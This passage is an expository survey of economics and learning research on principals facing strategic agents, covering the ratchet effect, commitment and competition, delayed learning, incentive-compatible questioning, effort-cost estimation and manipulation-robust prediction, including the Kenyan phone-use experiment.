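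An agent that picks at random averages zero, but one that alternates between heads and tails wins every second round. The principal sits out when the record is even. The agent then shows heads, which puts heads ahead in the record, so the principal bets on heads in the next round and the agent wins by showing tails.

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) uses this game as an example. It defines the agent's "deception bonus" as how much more the agent earns from its best sequence of actions than from the best fixed strategy it could have announced in advance. A fixed strategy may be random, so being unpredictable doesn't count as deception.

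The bonus can be arbitrarily large in some games and zero in others, so it was measured in simulated games with random payoffs. It was substantial when one side's gain was the other's loss, and it grew with the number of actions. When the two sides' payoffs were independent, so that some outcomes were good for both, the bonus was consistently low. In both kinds of game it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the simulated principal didn't become harder to fool with experience.

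Employment and trade are probably closer to the second kind of game, since both sides gain from dealing with each other. But the two sides compete over how to divide that gain, and the ratchet effect concerns that division. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that finding even an approximately best sequence against this kind of principal is computationally hard in general, though manageable when the agent has few actions or the principal has a short memory.

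### Promises and competition

The most direct remedy is for the principal to commit to future terms. If the firm in the experiment could promise to keep the second-stage fee at 30, an able worker would produce 100 in both stages and earn 105 instead of 92.5. The firm would collect 45 in total, the same as it gets from a worker who hides, and would also learn the worker's type. But once it knew the type, it could collect another 36 by breaking the promise, so the worker has to be sure that the firm can't break it.

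Competition between firms can take the place of a promise. In 1992, Yoshitsugu Kanemoto and Bentley MacLeod showed that outside offers can protect able workers who reveal their ability, even if the other firms never saw how much those workers produced. Charness and colleagues tested this by letting two firms make offers to each worker. Able workers then chose the high output in all 180 cases, and 97 percent of them had at least one offer with the low fee. Their current firm still tried to charge the high fee in 54 cases (30 percent), and the worker left in 51 of those.

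In a third version of the game, each firm could choose between two workers. Able workers hid in only 12 percent of cases, and one person accounted for more than half of those. The firms did exploit what they learned, charging the high fee after 94 percent of high outputs. Workers revealed themselves anyway because hiding was no longer profitable. After a low output, firms turned to the other worker first 37 percent of the time and charged the high fee in 46 percent of cases. A worker has little reason to invest in misleading a firm that may not keep them. So competition on either side of the market helped firms learn, but only competition between firms protected workers who were open about their ability.

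### Many agents at once

A principal that can't make binding promises might try to pay for the information in advance. Suppose the principal buys for two years from the supplier whose cost per unit was either 1 or 2, and in the first year offers the earlier menu of 4 units for 6 or 2 units for 4. A low-cost supplier makes a profit of 2 in the first year from either contract. If it takes the larger one, it reveals its cost, and the principal offers 4 units for 4 in the second year, which leaves it no profit. If it takes the smaller one, the principal assumes that its cost is high and offers 3 units for 6, which gives it a second-year profit of 3.

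To make revealing as attractive as hiding, the principal has to leave the low-cost supplier a profit of 5 in the first year, for example by paying 9 for 4 units. But a high-cost supplier could make those 4 units for 8, keep 1 and leave. The principal can prevent this by buying 5 units for 10 instead, since the low-cost supplier still keeps 5 and the high-cost one gains nothing. This is wasteful because the fifth unit costs more to make than it is worth to the principal, and the waste increases with the number of years the supplier has to be compensated for.

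With more years ahead, the principal would have to spread the reward over several of them, and the supplier would have to trust the principal again. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024) shows how a principal that deals with many agents can earn that trust. In the model, the principal can commit only to the current period's contract, but every agent can see whether the principal keeps its promises. If it cheats one agent, those who haven't yet revealed their type never will.

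The threat works only if some agents still have something to reveal, so low-cost agents come forward a few at a time. Each one starts in a reward phase, when the principal orders more than the efficient quantity at the high-cost price, as in the contract for 5 units. The orders and payments then decline until the principal pays only the agent's actual cost. If revelation is possible at all, every low-cost agent eventually comes forward. In the supplier example, with equal numbers of each type, the principal would eventually earn close to 6.25 a year from each supplier, as if it had always known their costs, compared with 4.5 if nobody revealed anything.

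For very patient players, this works exactly when the information still to come is worth more than the cost of keeping past promises for another period. That cost includes the rewards the principal still owes and the waste from ordering too much. However, Ekmekci and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Dino Gerardi and Lucas Maestri that a single agent in an endless relationship between patient parties reveals nothing unless high-cost types are rare.

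Ekmekci and colleagues found contracts at Chinese universities that resemble the ones in their model. The theory gives a reason to let employees or suppliers compare notes, since a principal that can cheat them in secret cannot show that it won't.

### Learning slowly on purpose

A principal can also make lying unprofitable by waiting before it uses what it learns. This works if the agent cares less about the future than about the present. Suppose the freelancer gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before, and the client promises not to let today's answer affect its terms for the next 35 rounds. The freelancer would give up 0.3 today by declining the first trial offer. Better terms could bring it at most 0.8 a round more than other work, and because they would begin only after those 35 rounds, their total value today is less than 0.2, so the freelancer accepts the offer.

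The freelancer may still lie about offers that are only slightly better than its other work, because it loses almost nothing by declining them. With this delay, it could pass off its other work as worth up to about 0.38 instead of 0.2, but not 0.9. A longer delay reduces the remaining error.

Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, build a full learning method on this idea. If rewards lie between −B and B, the agent's discount factor is γ and the principal waits ℓ rounds, then the agent never gives up more than

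2Bγ^ℓ / (1 − γ)

in the current round to influence later ones. With B = 1, getting this below 0.1 takes about 50 rounds if γ is 0.9, and about 760 if γ is 0.99. While it waits, the principal can repeat its previous terms or offer terms that don't depend on the agent's report.

In this model, the agent has a new private type each round and reports it, truthfully or not. The principal then acts according to a rule it has announced, and the agent takes an action the principal can't see. The principal starts out knowing neither side's reward function. It learns what each type wants through a search similar to halving, then chooses rules with enough margin for error that honest reporting remains the agent's best choice. Its regret over T rounds grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with a principal that knew everything and faced an agent that ignored the future. This is about the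 same rate as for simpler problems with cooperative agents, because the necessary delay grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

Wu and colleagues allow the agent to know the whole model, including the principal's algorithm. The principal has to stick to that algorithm, so it promises how it will learn instead of promising future prices. The agent also has to be less patient than the principal, because a freelancer who valued next year's income as much as today's would be willing to wait out any delay.

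### Questions that make truth pay

Experimenters face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose an experimenter wants to learn how much a person values a raffle ticket, and the person values it at $3 and cares only about average gains. The experimenter could ask seven questions, each offering a choice between the ticket and a different sure amount from $1 to $7, then pick one question at random and give the person what they chose. Since no answer affects any other question, the person does best to answer each one truthfully.

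To save time, an experimenter might search by halving instead, which takes only three questions. But *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows that carrying out one randomly chosen answer then no longer makes honest answers best for the agent, because early answers determine the later offers.

| What the person does | Amounts offered | What the person takes | Average value |
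|---|---|---|---|
| Answers truthfully | $4, $2, $3 | $4, ticket, $3 | $3.33 |
| Pretends the ticket is worth $5 | $4, $6, $5 | Ticket, $6, $5 | $4.67 |

Raising the offer a dollar at a time until the person accepts doesn't solve the problem, because people gain by holding out. Someone who values the ticket at $3 and accepts at $3 ends up with $3 in value, whichever question the experimenter picks. If they hold out until $7, they have a one-in-seven chance of getting $7 and otherwise get the ticket, for an average of $3.57. Someone who values the ticket at $2 would hold out just as long, so the experimenter couldn't tell the two apart.

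Echenique and Prasad make holding out less attractive by lowering the chance that the experimenter pays the final amount as that amount rises. If the chance falls by two thirds with each extra dollar, the person who values the ticket at $3 will hold out for $4 but no more. Everyone overstates by exactly one step, so the experimenter can subtract it. These payments depend only on where the questions end, so the experimenter can go back to halving, which takes far fewer questions.

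However, the incentives become very weak. If the experimenter always pays a final amount of $1, the chance is only 1 in 27 at $4, and holding out for $5 would cost the person about a cent. Someone who isn't paying attention might easily give the wrong answer.

Echenique and Prasad also study how to learn a person's beliefs using a scoring rule, which pays according to what the person reports and what then happens. Under the spherical scoring rule, the payment is proportional to the probability the person gave to the actual outcome, divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the probabilities they gave. The table shows payments in dollars, scaled to a maximum of 100, for someone who believes the chance of rain is 80 percent.

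| Reported chance of rain | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Average payment the person expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 80% | 97.0 | 24.3 | 82.5 |
| 90% | 99.4 | 11.0 | 81.7 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |

The honest report pays best on average, as it did in Ramdas's contracts for drug trials. Echenique and Prasad turn this into a series of simple choices. Each question offers two of these payment schemes, one for each of two beliefs that earlier answers haven't ruled out. The person's choice rules out some of the remaining beliefs, and the experimenter pays only according to the last choice. By then, both schemes belong to beliefs close to the one the person's answers imply. Someone who pretends to think rain has an even chance ends up choosing between two schemes worth about $70.7, while an honest person chooses between two worth about $82.5.

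With n possible outcomes, the number of questions needed to learn the belief to within ε, and to keep the gain from lying below τ, grows like

n^(3/2) × log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ)).

Running a separate binary search for each outcome would take about n log(n/ε) questions, but the person could steer the last search to a generous offer. For 10 outcomes and a reasonably small τ, ensuring that honesty is in the person's interest multiplies the number of questions by about seven, ignoring constants. The guarantee assumes that the person cares only about the average payment and the experimenter can observe the outcome and pay accordingly.

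### Paying for research

The person in the rain example already has a belief, but an investor who hires an analyst needs the analyst to do research first and then report the result honestly. Suppose a company is equally likely to succeed or fail, and a study predicts the result correctly 80 percent of the time. The investor pays a bonus b for a correct prediction. Guessing earns the analyst b/2 on average, while doing the study earns 0.8b minus its cost, so the analyst does the study if it costs no more than 0.3b. If the analyst switches from guessing to studying when the bonus reaches $50, the study must cost the analyst $15.

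*Online Information Acquisition* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and Gatti, 2024) uses this switching point to estimate costs when the principal doesn't know how accurate the research is. It assumes the principal starts with a scoring rule for each kind of research that makes the agent choose it and report honestly. For any two kinds, the principal tries a mixture of their rules, sees what the agent does and halves the gap between the rules. In the example, the principal might start from bonuses of $20 and $100, then try $60, $40 and $50. Once the principal has two nearly identical rules that lead to different choices, it uses each many times and compares the average payments. Near a bonus of $50, the analyst earns about $40 with the study and $25 without it, so the study costs about $15. If the agent chooses a third kind of research during the search, the principal splits the search in two and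 adds the results.

The principal also estimates how informative each kind of research is. It then calculates the best payments from its estimates and mixes in a small amount of a rule that strictly rewards honesty, so that errors in the estimates don't give agents a reason to lie. The principal's regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best earlier result for a single agent.

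When there are several analysts, their findings may be related, so it can be worth basing each one's pay partly on what the others report. Cacciamani and colleagues avoid such payments while the principal is still estimating costs, because they would make each analyst's best choice depend on what the others did. The principal then couldn't tell whether an analyst was responding to the bonus or to a colleague.

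The method requires the principal to see which kind of research each agent does, which may be hard when the work is reading and thinking. It also assumes that agents respond only to the current payment rule. With a $60 bonus, the analyst in the example would lose just $3 by guessing instead of studying. If this and similar refusals to study persuaded the investor that it had to pay $80, the analyst would gain $24 on every later study. The investor would then face the same problem as the firm with the able worker, and would need a binding promise, a rival bidder or a long delay to get an honest answer.

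## Estimating costs of effort and manipulation from real behaviour

Most of the agents so far have been hypothetical or simulated, so they responded to incentives exactly as the models assumed. Harry Paarsch and Bruce Shearer estimated how real workers respond, using the payroll records of a tree-planting firm in British Columbia. The firm paid workers by the tree, with higher rates for steep or rocky ground. Planting is harder there, so workers planted fewer trees where the rate was higher.

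Paarsch and Shearer separated the effect of pay from that of site difficulty by assuming that the firm paid just enough at each site to keep its workers, so that a higher rate meant a harder site. In 1999 they used this assumption to estimate that a 1 percent higher rate would raise effort by about 2.1 percent. They later ran a field experiment that changed the rate, and output rose by only about 0.4 percent for each 1 percent of extra pay. Conditions may have differed, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about estimates that rely on assumptions about how the principal set its terms.

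Their comparison of piece rates with fixed wages got more support from later work. Using payroll records, they estimated in 2000 that workers planted about 23 percent more trees under piece rates, partly because they planted less carefully. Shearer then randomly assigned planters to the two kinds of pay and reported in 2004 that they planted about 20 percent more under piece rates.

### Predicting the response to new pay

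In *What Motivates Effort?*, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) had nearly 10,000 people online press two keys alternately for ten minutes, earning a point for each pair of presses. Different groups received different pay per point. In their model, a person keeps going until the effort cost of one more point equals the pay for it plus some motivation unrelated to pay. They fitted this model to the averages for three groups and used it to predict two others. They tried two versions, in which the cost of one more point rises either as a power of the number of points or exponentially.

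| Pay per 100 points | Average points | Power curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,521 | Used in fitting | Used in fitting |
| 1 cent | 2,029 | Used in fitting | Used in fitting |
| 10 cents | 2,175 | Used in fitting | Used in fitting |
| 4 cents | 2,132 | 2,116 | 2,117 |
| 0.1 cents | 1,883 | 1,893 | 1,883 |

Both curves predict the two new groups to within 1 percent, but they give different estimates of the hidden quantities. The exponential curve's estimate of the motivation unrelated to pay is nearly five times the power curve's. The new rates also lay between rates already tried, so the test is weak evidence of what people would do for a dollar.

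In *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair (2011) studied three years of records for 87 salespeople at a US contact lens manufacturer. The firm paid commission only on sales between a quota and a ceiling, and good results could raise later quotas. Salespeople who had reached the ceiling, or had no hope of reaching the quota, had little reason to keep selling. Misra and Nair used the resulting swings in sales to estimate the cost of effort, then recommended a plan without quotas or ceilings.

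After the firm adopted the new plan, salespeople changed their behavior as the model predicted, and revenue rose by 9 percent, or about $12 million a year. This tested the model under incentives not used to fit it, but a comparison with earlier sales can't rule out other causes of growth. The result also doesn't confirm the exact costs, because removing a ceiling on commission would encourage more sales under many different costs.

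### What one pay experiment tells a principal

A firm that only wants to improve its current contract slightly may not need a full model. George Georgiadis and Michael Powell (2022) argue in *A/B Contracts* that a single experiment can be enough. The firm keeps some workers on the old contract, gives others a slightly different one and compares the results.

Suppose 30 percent of jobs turn out poor, 40 percent fair and 30 percent good. The firm adds $1 to the pay for a good job, and the shares become 27, 41 and 32 percent. A little more effort therefore raises the share of fair jobs by 1 percentage point and the share of good jobs by 2. From this, the firm can predict the effect of adding the dollar to fair jobs instead. The same extra effort would raise the worker's expected bonus by only half as much, so the worker would increase effort by about half as much. The firm would also pay the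 bonus on more jobs, so adding the dollar to good jobs is better.

The argument requires effort to vary in only one way. If planters can work both faster and more carefully, an experiment that rewards speed doesn't show what a reward for care would do. The firm also has to know how workers value money, and the prediction holds only for small changes.

For larger changes, Nemanja Antić and Georgiadis use past contracts to bound what an agent might do, and look for a contract that does well even in the worst case. The earlier agent succeeded 60 percent of the time for a bonus of 0.3. A higher bonus never makes success less likely, so a bonus of 0.4 must bring a success rate of at least 60 percent. If success is worth 0.8 to the principal, that guarantees a profit of 0.24, compared with the 0.30 it already earns at 0.3. A cautious principal would therefore stay at 0.3. But if the agent's costs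 are p²/4, as in the earlier example, a bonus of 0.4 would have earned 0.32. The guarantee depends only on the model, and a principal that always follows it may never learn that another bonus would have earned more.

### Changing behavior to get a better decision

A lender that judges applicants by how they use their phones gives them a reason to use their phones differently. The lender wants to know an applicant's natural behavior but sees behavior that the applicant may have changed at some cost. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification when the decision is yes or no.

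Lenders often respond to manipulation by keeping the rule secret and refitting it when it stops working. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulate a case where this fails. A standard rule has a squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it, but about 4,200 once people respond to it. Refitting produces a rule with an error of about 1,500. People then change their behavior again, and the next refit produces a rule close to the first. This cycle continues even after a thousand rounds. A rule that allows for people's responses from the start has an error of about 7.

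To build such a rule, the lender needs to know how costly each behavior is to change. Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behavior by Δ costs cΔ²/2. If the rule pays β for each unit of the behavior, a person moves from their natural level x to

x + β/c.

If everyone had the same cost c, they would all change their behaviour by the same amount, and the lender could subtract it. But if costs differ, so that some applicants send 50 extra texts and others send none, the lender can't tell who would have sent many texts anyway.

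### The Kenyan experiment

Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app paid people the same whatever they did, which showed their natural behavior. In other weeks it offered a randomly chosen payment for one behavior, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers estimated the costs of changing behavior from how much people changed what they did in response to these payments.

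| Behavior | Estimated cost c | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The order is plausible, but the individual figures are imprecise. A simpler regression gives 25 extra texts for each cent of incentive, with a standard error of 16. People also differ in their ability to manipulate, with those at the 90th percentile finding it about twice as easy as those at the 10th. Rewarding one behavior can also change another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring. Björkegren and colleagues could measure few of these side effects well, so their final model leaves them out.

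They then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for example, that they had a high income. Some people faced a standard rule and others a robust one designed to account for manipulation. The standard income rule rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts, and penalized outgoing texts. The robust rule put much less weight on outgoing texts and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are a little harder to manipulate. The app showed the exact formula to some participants and hid it from others.

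The table gives the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error) over all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behavior | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Model's prediction if people see the formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Experiment, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Experiment, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When people could see the formula, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower than the standard rule's, a statistically significant reduction. For income alone, the reduction was 5 percent and could easily be chance. Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23 percent. If a lender switched from a hidden standard rule to a published robust rule, its error would rise by only 9 percent.

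This was a test under new incentives, because the training weeks had rewarded one behavior at a time, while the final rules combined up to three. Many people took part in both stages, but the results were similar without the cases where someone had already practiced a behavior in the rule.

The experiment supports the robust rule more strongly than it supports the cost estimates. The model predicted the robust rule's error well, but it overestimated how much manipulation would raise the standard rule's error by a factor of about four. The robust rule gives little weight to behaviors that are easy to change, so its error would be fairly predictable even if the cost estimates were somewhat wrong.

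Björkegren and colleagues also had to choose a figure for how much people's ability to manipulate varies in unobserved ways. They set it by rule of thumb during the experiment. Afterwards they corrected some mistakes in the cost estimates and reset the figure so that the corrected method would produce rules like those already in use. The model's predictions in the table use these later estimates, while the errors in the last two rows come directly from people's behavior.

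### Cheaper ways to estimate the costs

An experiment like this takes months. In an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) instead asked 13 experts and 158 online workers how a typical Kenyan would respond to payments for various behaviors. The answers implied a cost of 3.8 for sending a text, about a hundred times the experimental estimate. In simulations, a rule based on the survey still reduced the predicted error for income from 3.88 to 3.64, close to the 3.59 of a rule based on the experiment, but it brought no improvement for intelligence. Nobody has tried the survey-based rules on real people, so this comparison depends on the cost model.

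A lender may also see each applicant only once. To imitate this, Björkegren and colleagues repeatedly drew one random week for each participant and re-estimated the costs. Averaged over many draws, the costs were almost identical to those from the full data. This suggests the method doesn't depend on following individuals over time, although a lender would have only one such draw, so its estimates would be noisier.

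### When the assumed cost is slightly wrong

The rules in Kenya paid slightly more for a slightly higher score, so a small error in the assumed cost changed the payments only slightly. A lender that approves everyone above a cutoff can do much worse if its assumed cost is wrong. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) prove in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that for any two different costs, there is a population in which a rule that makes no mistakes under one cost is no better than a coin toss under the other.

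Suppose a loan is worth 10 to every applicant and the lender thinks raising a score by one point costs 1. Half the applicants would repay and have a natural score of 50.5. The others would default and have a natural score of 49.5. The lender sets the cutoff at 60. Good applicants will spend 9.5 to reach it, but bad ones would have to spend 10.5, more than the loan is worth, so the lender makes no mistakes.

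| True cost per point | Cost to a good applicant | Cost to a bad applicant | Who gets a loan | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.55 | 9.45 | Everyone | 50% |
| 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 | Good applicants | None |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 11.55 | Nobody | 50% |

Assuming that manipulation is easy is also risky. It leads the lender to set a high cutoff, and good applicants who can't reach it don't get loans.

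Few real populations bunch so tightly around a cutoff. But Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that small errors can also be harmful when each group's features follow an ordinary bell curve, especially when there are many features. The features that are cheapest to change matter most. If changing a set of features by amounts Δₖ costs √(Σ cₖΔₖ²), someone willing to spend u can raise their score by at most

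u × √(Σ βₖ²/cₖ),

where βₖ is the weight on feature k. An error in a small cₖ therefore changes this limit far more than an equal error in a large one.

As a remedy, they propose that the lender choose a range of plausible costs and look for the rule whose worst error over that range is smallest. Their method finds the cost in the range at which the current rule performs worst, adjusts the rule to perform better at that cost, and repeats. The computer can search over one number instead of every combination of costs, because the costs affect the rule's performance only through the limit above. After T rounds, the rule is within about 1/√T of the best possible on the measure the method uses in place of the error rate.

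The guarantee is a theorem, not a result from real applicants, and it holds only if the true cost lies in the chosen range. It also doesn't help the lender in the example. If the cost could be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, every cutoff misclassifies half the applicants in the worst case. The lender would first have to narrow the range or find a feature that separates the two groups more widely.

### Costs from behavior before and after a rule

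A lender that has already published a rule may be able to narrow its range of cost estimates without randomizing payments. In *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction*, Bracale, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) compare the distribution of people's features before and after a rule takes effect, without needing to track individuals.

With a single feature, the method matches people by rank. Suppose a rule makes each extra point worth 6, and the median rises from 40 to 43 while the 90th percentile rises only from 80 to 81. People stop when another point would cost more than it is worth, so the third point at the median and the first point at the 90th percentile must each cost about 6. With several features, the method looks for the cost function that best matches the two populations.

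No finite number of published rules can determine a fully general cost function, so Bracale and colleagues restrict the function to a broad family that includes the quadratic costs used in Kenya. Within this family, one before-and-after comparison is enough to determine the function if the benefit from the feature grows more and more slowly and eventually peaks. The bound on the estimation error shrinks slowly when there are many features. Halving the bound requires twice as many people when there is one feature and 16 times as many when there are four.

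Matching by rank also assumes that people with the same features face the same cost. In Kenya their costs differed, and a person who finds manipulation easy can overtake one who doesn't in rank. The before-and-after totals would not show this change.

Bracale and colleagues tested the method on real credit records with simulated borrower responses. With data on 200 people before the responses and 200 after, the method recovered the cost well when given the correct benefit of a better score. Given the wrong benefit, it estimated the cost incorrectly but still predicted how borrowers would respond, even to rules with somewhat higher stakes than the one used for fitting. The predictions got worse as the stakes rose further, because borrowers moved into ranges where the data contained few people.
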